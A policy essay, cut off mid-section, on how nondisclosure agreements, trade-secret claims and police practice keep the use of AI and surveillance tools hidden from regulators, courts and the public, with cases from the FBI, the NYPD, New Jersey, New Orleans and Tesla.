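# Private contracts that keep AI use secret, and what they cost public oversight

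## How contracts hide the use of AI, and who would otherwise find out

A Texas county signed a nondisclosure agreement with a developer working on a project there, then received a public request for information about the project. County officials asked whether the agreement allowed them to refuse. The Texas Association of Counties' *Does an NDA prevent disclosure under the Texas Public Information Act?* (2026) explains that it did not where state law required release.

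Companies and public bodies sign contracts that keep information about artificial intelligence (AI) secret. A contract may forbid a customer to say that it uses an AI system, to name its supplier, or to describe what happened when the system failed. This secrecy mostly concerns deployment, meaning the use of a system for real work in a particular place, rather than development. Those who would otherwise find out include regulators, journalists, academic researchers and the people the system makes decisions about. Regulators lose situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of which AI systems are in use, where, by whom and with what results.

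### Who promises what

Five kinds of contract term do most of the work.

| Instrument | What the signer promises | Whom it usually binds |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreement (NDA) | Not to reveal specified information | Suppliers, customers, outside testers, employees, sometimes public officials |
| Gag clause | Not to speak about a product's faults or about its use | Customers, users, workers |
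| Non-disparagement clause | Not to criticise the other party, even with true statements | Often departing employees and people who settle a dispute |
| Ban on naming the supplier or customer | Not to say who is on the other side of the deal | Either side |
| Confidential settlement | Not to reveal the terms on which a dispute ended, and often the facts behind it | The person who complained and the organisation that settled |

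These clauses overlap, and a single document can contain several of them, but their differences matter in practice. An NDA covers listed information, so a former employee who signed one can usually say that a product is bad as long as she reveals nothing on the list. A non-disparagement clause bars that criticism too. A ban on naming the supplier harms people who never signed anything, such as a rejected job applicant, who can hardly complain about a screening company she has never heard of.

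A contract binds only those who agree to it, but the signers are also the people who know most. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a law-journal article on secrecy in automated decisions, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) note that companies can require researchers, partners and sometimes business customers to sign NDAs before they see proprietary information. Contracts can also limit what people may find out, as well as what they may repeat. The article cites the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy on ChatGPT's terms of use, which forbid many forms of reverse engineering.

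### What a records request can reach

A public-records law lets anyone ask for documents that government holds. Congress passed the federal one, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in 1966, and all 50 states have their own. Officials must release a requested document unless they can cite a legal ground for withholding it, and promising a supplier to keep it secret does not give them one.

In 2020 the firm Appriss argued that it had supplied information to a public board in the expectation of confidentiality. The Texas Attorney General replied that expecting or requesting confidentiality does not make information confidential, and that a public body cannot use a contract to "overrule or repeal" the state's records act. The Nebraska Attorney General (2025) reached the same conclusion about settlements, which are public records in that state when a public body is a party, even if they include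 a confidentiality clause. California's legislature wrote the principle into law. *Government Code section 7928.801*, as published by Public.Law, makes any signed contract for goods or services with a state or local agency a public record, including its price and payment terms, and voids any clause that declares the contract to be the vendor's confidential record. The section keeps every other exemption, so a requester may get the contract but not the technical material behind it.

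The gap is larger when the supplier holds the documents. According to the Knight Institute essay *Transparency's AI Problem*, neither FOIA nor its state equivalents directly reach the private vendors who sell AI to government. FOIA covers only records that an agency "controls", and courts have often read that word to exclude technology that the agency merely licenses. Under that reading, requesters cannot get a licensed tool's source code, and often cannot get its training data either. The essay gives the example of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003. NASA received dozens of FOIA requests, but United Space Alliance, the contractor with the main responsibility for the shuttle, did not have to open its files. Agencies often rely on contractors for AI too. In an early count of 157 uses by federal agencies, nearly half came from commercial vendors or from partnerships with them.

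Some legislatures have extended public records laws to some contractors' records. The District of Columbia's law covers any record that a private contractor produces or collects while performing a public function under contract (D.C. Office of Open Government, *Contracts Procurement & FOIA*, 2026).

Public records requests work much better when public employees use AI themselves and the agency can access the traces. In Washington State, requesters obtained city employees' ChatGPT logs and learned that staff were using the chatbot to draft messages to the public. *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), from the California Special Districts Association (CSDA), advises the association's members that prompts may count as records employees "prepared", outputs as records they "used", and logs as records the agency "retained", even on a vendor's servers.

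### Exemption 4, before and after 2019

FOIA's fourth exemption matters most for suppliers. It protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency got from a person or company, if that information is "privileged or confidential".

A trade secret, broadly, is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. FOIA doesn't define the term, but FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* describes two definitions that courts have used. Until 1983, most judges relied on the broad one in the Restatement of Torts, a standard summary of American law. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., then adopted a narrower one. Information that meets neither definition may still be protected, because Exemption 4 also covers "confidential" commercial information. Companies put the label "confidential business information"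 on material they give a regulator but want kept from the public. Congress never defined "confidential", and courts have interpreted it in two quite different ways.

The same Washington court gave the older answer in 1974, in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*. Commercial information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it, and somebody had to show the harm. In 1992 the court confined this test to information that companies had to submit. Information they provided voluntarily was confidential as long as they did not customarily make it public.

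In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about food stamps, the Supreme Court replaced the test. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for five years of data on the shops that accepted food stamps. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld how much each had redeemed. After a trial, a district judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed. The Department of Justice's official summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion that "confidential" meant in 1966 what it means now, "private" or "secret". Information qualifies without proof of harm, at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to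 the government under an assurance of privacy.

Suppose a supplier has to give an agency its software's error rates, and a court counts these as commercial information. Under the 1974 test, to keep them secret, the company would have needed evidence that competitors could use the figures against it, or the agency would have needed evidence that future suppliers would withhold such information. Under the 2019 test, the figures can stay secret, whether they are valuable or just bad, if the company keeps such figures to itself and the agency led it to expect privacy.

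Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, foresaw this. He agreed that the 1974 test was too strict but wanted to keep requiring "genuine harm" to the owner's business, not just embarrassment. He wrote that a tool for examining dealings between government and business "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it ...". Gorsuch answered that this was a policy argument. He wrote that Congress had wanted a balance, and that firms that trust the government's assurances are more willing to join its programmes and supply the information it needs.

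The Court left open whether the government must have assured a company that its information would stay private. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* tells agencies to consider in every case whether they gave such an assurance, which can be implied, for example by a long habit of protecting similar records. *Exemption 4* (2024), a set of training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals, goes further and says that a company that keeps information private can also succeed where the government gave no sign either way. On that rule, an agency that says nothing about publication has in effect chosen secrecy. An agency can avoid this by telling the supplier beforehand that it will publish, since the department's guidance then treats the information as no longer confidential. The guidance adds that a supplier will often struggle to keep secret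 what the government paid.

The ruling's reach is still uncertain. Congress amended FOIA in 2016 so that agencies may withhold a record only when they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. That requirement may restore part of what the Court removed, and the Knight Institute essay describes the breadth of the protection as unsettled. A court has since applied the exemption to automated driving in a case over Tesla's redacted crash reports.

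### Why a weak promise still works

An NDA cannot override FOIA, but since 2019 it can help an agency justify withholding records in federal cases, which it could not do under the earlier harm test. It shows that the supplier insists on privacy and that the agency agrees, the two facts the Supreme Court asked about. An official who signs one has probably helped create the basis for the exemption that the agency will later cite.

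Getting business information released can also take years. Federal agencies first notify the company that submitted it and ask for its views, and a company that objects can go to court. In the food-stamp case, seven years passed between the first court decision and the last. The Department of Agriculture was ready to give up after it lost at trial, and the appeal went ahead only because a grocers' trade group, the Food Marketing Institute, intervened to bring it. A local newspaper or a university researcher with the same kind of request might well have stopped earlier.

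Deterrence is harder to observe. A clerk who finds an NDA in the file may refuse the request and leave the requester to appeal. An official may worry about a lawsuit for breach of contract, even where the clause would be void. People also can't request documents about an AI system unless they suspect it exists. Nobody knows how many requests are never made for this reason, because they leave no record.

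### The reporting chain

Records requests can reveal a failure, but more often the news gets out because someone close to the event files an incident report with an authority or a public database. An incident report is a record of harm or near-harm involving an AI system. It is useful to outsiders only if four conditions hold: someone knows that AI was involved, that person is free to say so, a body receives the report, and outsiders can use the record. These conditions form a reporting chain. Only a share of the cases that meet one condition also meet the next, so the share of incidents that outsiders can learn about this way is the product of all four shares.

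In an invented example, 1,000 incidents happen in a year. In 60 percent of them someone knows that AI played a part, and half of those people are free to speak. Half of the reports they could make reach a body that collects them, and 80 percent of the resulting records are usable. That leaves 120 usable records (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). The table, whose figures are also invented, shows how many incidents remain after each step and how the result changes when two of the shares change.

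| Invented case | Someone knows | Free to say so | A body receives it | Outsiders can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six in ten know, half under a gag | 600 | 300 | 150 | 120 |
| Six in ten know, no gags | 600 | 600 | 300 | 240 |
| One in ten knows, half under a gag | 100 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| One in ten knows, no gags | 100 | 100 | 50 | 40 |

Removing every gag doubles the number of usable records, whether knowledge is common or rare. But where only one person in ten knows that AI was involved, the number rises only from 20 to 40, and 960 incidents still have no usable record. Keeping the gags but raising knowledge to six in ten would increase the number from 20 to 120. If knowledge stayed at one in ten, there could be no more than 100 usable records, even if every later step worked perfectly.

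The arithmetic holds only if changing one share leaves the others unchanged, which is unlikely to be quite true. People who are free to talk have more reason to find out whether AI is being used, so a ban on gag clauses might also raise knowledge a little. Contracts can also block information at more than one point. A clause against naming the supplier keeps people from knowing, a gag clause keeps those who know from speaking, and a successful claim under Exemption 4 means that only the regulator can use the report it holds. Knowledge can also be missing where no contract demands silence, as when film studios use AI and do not say so. Government registers, which are official lists of AI systems in use, are meant to provide that knowledge.

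### When secrecy deserves to win

Some reasons for keeping parts of an AI system secret are legitimate. A company that spends heavily on developing a system will spend less if rivals can copy it at once. People who know a system's rules can also game it by changing how they appear to it without changing what it is meant to measure. Tax authorities, for example, do not publish exactly what triggers an audit, and airports do not explain whom they pull aside. In some settings, publishing the details would help an attacker. Secrecy can also protect privacy, since a full explanation of a loan decision may expose the applicant's finances. NDAs can allow some openness, because a company may show an outside auditor far more under a promise of confidentiality than it would show the public.

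Cofone and Strandburg accept all this in principle but doubt how often it applies. They argue that gaming is a serious threat only when the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it should measure, people can alter the features it uses, doing so is worth the effort, and the change does not make them more deserving of the result. Nobody can game their age or the designer's choice of training data. The argument from investment is weak when an agency commissions a custom-built tool, since the price already covers development, but stronger for a product sold off the shelf. Even then, two ordinary limits on trade secrets tend to fail. Rivals may lawfully take a product apart or invent it independently, but a decision system's results are spread across thousands of people, and often only its owner has the data needed to build another.

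Their test for when such claims should yield draws on the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal relies on an agent that has its own interests and whose actions the principal cannot see. Here the principal is the public. The agents are government bodies, and also private firms in areas such as hiring, housing and credit, where the law already requires them to respect public aims like non-discrimination. An agent can fail the public first by choosing a cheap or biased system, and again by hiding that choice behind claims that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or let people game the system. Under the test, a court or regulator asks whether the secrecy protects something of value to the public or only the agent.

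Cofone and Strandburg would judge the case for secrecy by the system's error profile, which records how often it wrongly favours people and how often it wrongly penalises them, both overall and for each social group. The breakdown matters because an average can hide large differences. In one of their examples, a system is 90 percent accurate overall, but 97 percent accurate for one group and 65 percent for another. (This works out if the first group makes up about 78 percent of the people.) Publishing these figures helps neither cheats nor competitors, so they would make it compulsory for socially important decisions. If errors are rare for every group, they would give arguments for secrecy serious consideration. If errors are common, those arguments are mostly weak, because the system has little worth copying and cheating could do little further damage to its accuracy. In between, a marked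 disparity between groups, or a lopsided pattern of errors with no good explanation, creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the owner can try to rebut.

Their example in favour of secrecy is a gang's hideout that only members use, so anyone seen going in is almost certainly a member. If the police announced that they were identifying members this way, the method would stop working, because the gang could move or start inviting strangers. Keeping the method secret from the public is reasonable here, and someone independent can still check it, much as a magistrate reviews a request for a warrant.

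Cofone and Strandburg report that PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, had false positives of 99.4 to 99.9 percent, depending on the type of crime. They attribute this to incentives, since a police department will complain about a crime the software missed, while the people it wrongly flags have no say. The figures come from a 2023 *Wired* article about Plainfield, New Jersey, and may not hold for other departments. If they are close to typical, though, it is hard to take seriously a claim that the program's workings are too valuable to reveal.

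The test is weak in practice because usually the owner of a system is the one who can measure its errors. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an organisation that cannot produce an error profile for an important decision has already failed the minimum standard, and that regulators can compare outcomes between groups without knowing which decisions were correct. But someone must first know that the system exists. Most of the argument over trade secrets and gaming concerns how a system works, whereas many of the contracts at issue hide the fact that an organisation uses one at all. The case for hiding that is much weaker. Cofone and Strandburg count a system's intended uses among the things its owner can disclose without giving away trade secrets or inviting gaming, and cases like the hideout, where the method fails as soon as people learn of it, are rare.

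## Police surveillance tools kept out of budgets and court files

American police forces often argue that their surveillance tools stop working once offenders know about them. The best-documented precedent for this secrecy is a contract that the FBI wrote for a non-AI device that tracks mobile phones. Police have since also concealed their use of facial recognition and AI-written reports, often without a secrecy contract.

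### The FBI's agreement for phone trackers

A cell-site simulator, often called a StingRay, imitates a cell tower so that nearby phones connect to it. Police use it to find a suspect's phone or to identify the phones in an area. It also collects identifying numbers from bystanders' phones and can interrupt their service. For years the FBI made state and local police sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could buy one.

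The sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, signed a six-page version with eleven conditions. Without the FBI's written consent, the office could not disclose any information about the device in a civil or criminal case, beyond the "evidentiary results" it produced. The ban covered warrant applications, material owed to the defence and even answers to a court order. A deputy could tell a judge that a suspect had been in a certain building, but not how the police knew. If the FBI asked, the office also promised to seek dismissal of a case rather than reveal anything that might compromise the equipment.

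*Full disclosure at last*, from the records-request news site MuckRock, describes how this text came out in pieces. In October 2013 the FBI gave a copy to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had sued for it, but withheld three of the six pages and blacked out even the title. A year later police in Tacoma, Washington, released a copy with the title and signature page showing, which let MuckRock recognise the FBI's document as a standard form. A copy from Minnesota showed that the form had eleven conditions, six of them legible. The whole text appeared only after the New York Civil Liberties Union sued the Erie County sheriff and won. Judge Patrick NeMoyer rejected the county's arguments, writing of the FBI's instructions, "If that is not an instruction that affects the public, nothing is." Dozens of agencies had signed the form, each subject to its own state's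 records law, which probably made it harder to keep secret than a single federal document.

In 2015 the FBI told the *Washington Post* that the agreements did not stop police from disclosing that they had used a StingRay. It said it would require dismissal of a case only as a last resort and had not yet invoked that term. By then local officers had testified that the agreements forbade them to acknowledge the devices, and in some cases prosecutors had settled rather than risk revealing details. Techdirt's *FBI Says It Has No Idea Why Law Enforcement Agencies Are Following*, a hostile commentary, compares the statement with the Erie County text and suggests that it could still be literally true. Local agencies may have read what they had signed and dropped cases without waiting for the FBI to ask. If so, counting only the times the FBI invoked the clause would understate its effect.

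In 2021, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FBI whether the nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) continued. The FBI at first refused to confirm or deny having any such records, and released them only after the ACLU sued. Nothing in the records from after 2018 suggested that the FBI still imposed NDAs on police who bought their own trackers, but it did still impose them on police who borrowed the FBI's. Under terms sent out in May 2020, borrowers had to treat what they learned only as a lead, never as primary evidence, and find independent, admissible evidence of the target's location. The FBI also said it would use "all appropriate legal means" to limit testimony about the technology. A defendant in such a case might see only the independent evidence and so have no reason to ask about a tracker.

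### New York's Special Expense fund

In March 2007 the New York Police Department (NYPD) signed a memorandum with the city's Comptroller, who oversees city spending, and several other city bodies, including the budget office. The memorandum let the police buy surveillance technology through confidential "Special Expense" contracts, outside the open procedure for city purchases. The department's reason was that the tools would work better if the public did not know about them, according to Justice Peter Moulton (2025) in *In the Matter of The Legal Aid Society*. The police also described the spending as vital to public safety, particularly to fighting terrorism, according to Government Technology.

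The department wanted the contracts to stay secret, so it kept them on paper in one restricted place. The Comptroller's office, which was supposed to watch the city's spending, could not keep unredacted copies. When the Legal Aid Society, a non-profit that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, later asked that office for its records, it received thousands of pages with even the suppliers' names blacked out. The police had made those redactions beforehand, so the office's own files did not show whom the city had paid.

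The fund paid for facial recognition, predictive policing software, iris scanners and cell-site simulators. The Legal Aid Society and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP) released the first documents, which Legal Aid announced in *LAS Condemns $159 Million in Secret NYPD Surveillance Contracts*. The two groups later put the total at nearly $3 billion, including more than $400 million for the Domain Awareness System, which gathers feeds from tens of thousands of cameras. The total includes cameras and other equipment as well as AI, so it is a poor measure of what the police spent on AI.

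In June 2020 the City Council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act by 44 votes to 6. The act requires the police to publish a policy on each surveillance technology, covering what it can do, who outside the department has access to it and how the department protects the information it produces. The mayor signed it on July 15. Two weeks later the Comptroller gave notice of ending the fund, saying the act would make much of the secrecy pointless, and the fund closed on August 27. The police began publishing their policies in April 2021 and had 37 online by early 2025. Critics accuse the police of ignoring the act's requirements, and the police deny it, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals court orders NYPD facial recognition contracts made public*.

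The old contracts remained secret. Jerome Greco, who runs Legal Aid's digital forensics unit, hoped to learn from them what each tool cost, how it was supposed to be used and what privacy safeguards the police had agreed to. In October 2020 Legal Aid requested the records under the state's Freedom of Information Law, listing the types of document that the police had agreed in 2010 to keep. The department answered in March 2021 that the request did not describe the records well enough for anyone to search for them, although they were stored together. When Legal Aid appealed, the department added that there were too many to review.

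The records totaled about 165,000 pages. At a 2023 hearing, the department's only witness, the lawyer who had overseen the fund, said that just he and one colleague knew enough to decide what to black out. The judge ordered the department to release the records in quarterly batches. The department appealed, and in February 2025 five appeals judges unanimously upheld the order.

Moulton, who wrote their opinion, found the department's evidence too vague. The witness had not said how many contracts there were, or roughly how many pages contained material the law exempts. He had barely mentioned the POST Act, although the department had by then described the same technologies on its website. Some contracts contained nondisclosure terms, but he did not say whether these covered the whole contract or only certain trade secrets. The department also argued that the papers were too sensitive to show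 an outside firm that might help with redactions. Moulton asked why the firm could not sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Two weeks after the ruling, a deputy police commissioner, Michael Gerber, told the City Council that the department would comply, according to the summary in citymeetings.nyc's *Inquiry into NYPD's special expense purchase contracts (SPEC agreements)* (2025). By late May the department had released nothing, and Legal Aid went back to court. In August 2025 the department released the first 470 pages, which included agreements for phone tracking, facial recognition and iris scanning, with redactions that Legal Aid considers unjustified. In November it released another 101 pages, about a camera system from the company SecureWatch24. An accompanying letter from the company claimed trade-secret protection for information including its prices, part numbers and quantities.

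The department released 571 pages in two quarters, about a third of one percent of the total. At that rate, it would need more than 140 years to finish. As of July 2026, Legal Aid's public timeline listed no further release.

Pinto (2026) reported in October, in *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records*, that a court may also hold the department in contempt over 13 other records requests, which STOP filed in 2023 and 2024. Some of these concern its dealings with the data-analysis company Palantir and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The POST Act ended the secret buying within weeks, but six years later the public has seen very little of what the police bought before it. The department has kept the rest secret mostly through delay, since the courts rejected its legal argument twice.

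### AI missing from case files

A defendant may not learn that police used facial recognition in his case, even where the public knows that the force has it. Officers start with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe photo, and the software compares it with a database of known faces. It returns a list of candidates, usually with a score for each, and officers choose whom to investigate. If they then show a candidate's picture to a witness and the witness recognises it, the case file may mention only the witness.

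In October 2024 the *Washington Post*, using records from departments in 15 states, reported on more than 1,000 investigations in which police had used facial recognition. Officers routinely failed to tell the people they arrested. Some wrote that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means", and others credited a witness or a colleague. Defendants who suspect a search can request disclosure, but Lesley (2026) points out in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, an analysis for EPIC, that courts have refused such requests as "too speculative". In effect, defendants need evidence of a search before they can obtain disclosure of it.

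Florida police used facial recognition to identify Willie Lynch as a possible drug dealer, but he did not learn before his trial that the system had given the match a confidence rating of one star. Lynch argued that prosecutors had broken the rule in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the US Supreme Court held that they must hand over evidence that favours the accused and is material to the case. The Florida court disagreed, because he had not shown a reasonable probability that the trial would have ended differently if the defence had seen the evidence. This would have been hard for Lynch to show, because he had never had the chance to question the officers about the match or examine the software.

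Some defendants learn of a search but are then told that its details are trade secrets. In 2019, New York prosecutors cited trade secrecy to withhold details of a search that had led police to a man accused of stealing a pair of socks.

Lesley counts 14 publicly known cases in which American police wrongly arrested someone after a false match. The real number is probably higher, because people who never learn about the search can't link their arrest to it. Nijeer Parks of New Jersey, one of the 14 people arrested, spent ten days in jail and waited almost a year for his case to end. He was innocent but considered a plea deal. If he had taken one, the false match might never have become public.

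Suppliers can encourage police not to disclose their surveillance tools. Vigilant Solutions, which sells cameras that read licence plates and record where each car was seen, advised officers in a training slide to leave the plate readers out of their reports. Officers were free to ignore the advice, and the slide does not show how many followed it. A defence lawyer given a report that left out the plate reader would have no reason to ask how reliable the device was.

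Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells police forces Draft One, software that writes first drafts of police reports from body-camera audio. The officer edits the draft and can paste it into the department's own records system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that the software did not keep the draft, so once the officer had closed the window, nobody could tell which words came from the AI. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create more disclosure work for its customers and for prosecutors.

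Suppose a police report says a suspect reached for his waistband, but the video doesn't show it. If the officer wrote that sentence, the defence can question his memory or honesty. If the AI wrote it, he signed a report he hadn't checked properly. But if the AI's draft wasn't kept, he can blame the software, and no one can prove him right or wrong. A records request wouldn't recover the draft either. People were able to obtain ChatGPT logs from cities in Washington State only because the logs still existed.

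| Case | What stayed hidden | How |
|---|---|---|
| FBI phone trackers | That police used one, and what it could do | Contract between the FBI and local police |
| New York's Special Expense fund | Suppliers, prices and terms | Agreement among city bodies, plus nondisclosure terms in some supplier contracts |
| Facial recognition in prosecutions | The search, and the other candidates | Police practice, sometimes backed by a trade-secret claim |
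| Licence-plate readers | Where a lead came from | Police practice, on a supplier's advice |
| Draft One | Which words the AI wrote | Product design |

A ban on nondisclosure agreements would have addressed the first case and part of the second, but not the other three, where nobody had agreed to secrecy.

### Does disclosure help offenders?

The FBI's reason for secrecy is that suspects who know what a tracker can do may take countermeasures. This is plausible, since a robber who knows that police can find his phone may leave it at home. The NYPD made much the same argument for its fund, and its lawyer testified that some of the contract papers would need redactions to ensure public safety.

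But here too, the case for hiding the mere use of a tool is weaker. Knowing where police had parked a tracker that night would help a suspect far more than knowing that they own one, especially after years of news coverage. The NYPD now describes on its website the kinds of technology it once bought in secret, and in the records suit it did not explain what further harm releasing the old contracts could do.

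The argument is even weaker after an arrest, because telling a defendant which photo the police searched with, and who else was on the list, reveals almost nothing that would help anyone evade a future search. People already know they can cover their faces. Source code is somewhat different, because gaming and copying are more realistic risks there.

Secrecy also protects tools that don't work. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, recalls that police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition on busy streets in 2001. The ACLU, where Stanley is a policy analyst, used the state's records law to get the system's logs. The system had made many errors and had not identified anyone in the police database. The department then admitted that it had not used the software for months. The disclosure seems unlikely to have helped offenders,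 and it helped end the push for live facial recognition that followed the September 11 attacks.

### What the defence can get in New Jersey

New Jersey's courts have tried to decide which facts about a search the defence should receive. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a robbery case, an appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over thirteen items, from the name of the software to its source code. The defendant had supported his request with a detailed expert statement. A trial judge then ordered the same items in a murder case, and the prosecution appealed.

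In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled on that appeal in *State v. Tybear Miles*, with Fasciale (2026) writing for all seven justices. The case began with a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched video recorded about two blocks away, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy", and gave police the man's Instagram name. An officer ran the profile picture through a facial recognition system, which returned Tybear Miles among several candidates. The informant later identified Miles's mugshot as Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and a former girlfriend picked him out in other footage, but no witness named him as the shooter.

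Prosecutors argued that the software was merely an "investigatory tool" that they would not use at trial, and that the informant's tip would have led police to Miles anyway. Similarly, the state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), told the court that facial recognition had played only a minimal role in the case.

The few pages that the defence received suggest otherwise, or at least that the search deserved a closer look. Miles ranked eighth out of ten candidates in one run, while five different pictures of him took the top five places in another. The state police said they had no record of any request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was unclear where the results had come from. Michael King, a biometrics expert, told the court that these systems find similar faces rather than a match, and that police may lower the threshold so that the list always fills.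 A place on the list may therefore mean little. EPIC (2025) and two other groups argued in a joint brief that every search carries its own risk of error, so the defence needs the details of the one police ran.

Fasciale rejected a fixed checklist. The court held that in most cases a fair trial requires the prosecution at least to identify the tools it used and explain how it used them. The defence may use this information to challenge the witnesses' identifications, criticise the investigation or point to someone else on the list. Requests for proprietary information are subject to a test from *State v. Pickett*, an earlier case about DNA software. Whoever wants to withhold the information must first show good cause, and the defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. A judge weighs, among other things, how specific the request is, what an expert says about it and whether a protective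 order could keep the material from competitors. Miles's lawyer admitted he did not know whether the source code would help the defence, so the court left that question open.

| What the defendant requested in *Arteaga* | Position after *Miles* |
|---|---|
| Software's name, maker, version and year | Prosecution must disclose |
| Analyst's report, name and training | Prosecution must disclose |
| Probe photo and every edited copy | Prosecution must disclose |
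| Candidate list, with ranks or scores | Prosecution had already handed over part |
| Results in federal accuracy tests | Prosecution must disclose |
| Error rates and how the maker or user calculated them | Prosecution must disclose key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
| Details of the photo database | Prosecution must disclose information about it, but the court did not say how much |
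| Facial measurements that the software uses, and their weights | The court did not address these by name; any proprietary part must pass the *Pickett* test |
| Source code | Prosecution may withhold it until the defendant shows a particularised need |

The result is close to what Cofone and Strandburg recommend, because it prioritizes a system's errors over its inner workings. The state's Attorney General had already conceded that it was prudent to disclose basic facts about how police used the software, such as the image they searched with and the candidates it returned. That concession counts against the broader claim that any disclosure endangers police work.

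The *Arteaga* defendant had asked whether the error rates came from tests or from real use, and the public defender's office argued in *Miles* that all such systems perform significantly worse under real conditions. A police force that has never measured its own errors may have only the published test results to hand over. The justices left it to the trial judge to decide what should happen if the prosecution cannot produce the information, which is a real possibility when the state police have no record of the search.

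The ruling helps most when the defence already knows that a search took place, as Miles's lawyers did. Lesley reads it more broadly, as requiring the state to disclose any use of facial recognition. She may be right, because New Jersey's rules require prosecutors to share relevant evidence without being asked. But prosecutors can share only what police have told them, and if police write only "investigative means" in a report, prosecutors may not know about the search either.

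The rest of the United States has no common standard. Lesley would like legislatures to copy an Idaho law on software that assesses defendants' risk before trial. The law gives defendants access to all the documents and data about the tool, and nobody can block a request for them by claiming a trade secret.

### California's rule for AI-written reports

California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the report itself. They must also record who used the AI and which video or audio it worked from. If police use AI to write all or part of a report, the report must say so, and the officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

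The defence can use the draft to check where the disputed sentence about the waistband came from. The rule also changes what suppliers can sell, because California police forces now need a way to save the drafts that Draft One was built to discard.

SB 524 still depends heavily on officers' honesty. An officer who pastes his notes into an ordinary chatbot on his own phone leaves no draft in the department's system, and the department will know only if he tells it. The law also concerns how reports are written, so a report that carries the AI notice can still say that police found the suspect by "investigative means".

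### City ordinances and New Orleans

New York's POST Act mainly requires the police to publish information. Other cities have also passed ordinances on police surveillance, and New Orleans went further by restricting use. Its ordinance banned facial recognition as a "surveillance tool" but allowed police to use it in some investigations, under conditions.

For two years officers got around the rule through Project NOLA, a private organisation run by a former New Orleans policeman, Bryan Lagarde. Its network has about 5,000 cameras, and the newer ones can recognise faces. Operators can set the system to send an alert when someone on a watch list walks past, or search up to 30 days of recordings for one person. The *Washington Post* revealed the arrangement in 2025 and reported that it had played a part in dozens of arrests. The police had not told the people they arrested about it. A review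 of facial recognition in New Orleans that Lesley cites covered 15 requests over a year. The two figures may not cover the same period, but they suggest that official counts can miss most police use of facial recognition.

The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, promised to follow the ordinance, and the department supposedly paused the arrangement. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, then obtained thousands of pages through records requests. According to Stanley, the emails show officers still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025, seven months after the pause, so he could find suspects. Wollenweber also found that the department had never ordered its officers to stop. The department dismissed his complaints, saying that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition.

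Stanley acknowledges that he has no proof of what happened after November 2025, but he thinks it is reasonable to assume the practice continued. Wollenweber has received no records from after that month.

Project NOLA has no NDA or contract with the New Orleans police department, and officers reached it through personal phones, texts and emails. The council therefore had no purchase to question, and journalists had no agreement to request. Because Project NOLA is a private body, it is also outside the public-records law, so Wollenweber could get only the messages that had passed through the police department's accounts.

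## Tesla's redacted crash reports

No law required Project NOLA to report its searches, but carmakers must report serious crashes that involve their driving software, and the federal government publishes the reports. Tesla files most of them and blacks out the parts that would explain what happened. Before it filed any such reports, Tesla had the people who tested its software accept nondisclosure agreements.

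### The testers' agreements

In October 2020 Tesla released a feature called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) to a small group of employees and customers. A car with FSD could follow a route through city streets, respond to stop signs and traffic lights, and make turns, but the driver was supposed to stay attentive. Tesla called the software a beta, or unfinished test version, but the testers used it on public roads. In 2021 the news outlet Vice obtained the testers' nondisclosure agreement, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles.

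The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, relies partly on drivers to report defects. On October 12, 2021, its chief counsel, Ann Carlson, wrote to Tesla about the company's agreements with drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. She had seen reports that the agreements limited how much unfavorable information about FSD testers could share, and barred them from discussing it with certain people. Carlson called any agreement "unacceptable" if it might keep testers from reporting safety concerns to NHTSA (NHTSA, 2021). She added that limits on what testers could say in public also made it harder for the agency to get safety information.

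The letter came with a legal order that gave Tesla until November 1 to hand over the agreements, explain how testers accepted them and state whether ordinary owners had to accept similar terms to use Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system. A late or incomplete answer could cost Tesla up to $22,992 a day.

It is unclear how the matter ended. The order required Tesla to provide documents and sworn answers, but not to cancel the agreements. The agreements may have mattered less by then. Claims Journal (2021) reported that they applied to the initial group of about 2,000 customers, and that Tesla had started to let in more drivers that week.

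Carlson's concern was practical. When NHTSA later investigated whether FSD was breaking traffic laws, it had 62 complaints to work from, compared with 14 crash reports from Tesla and four news stories. A gag on drivers would have threatened the complaints, the largest of these sources.

### What companies must report

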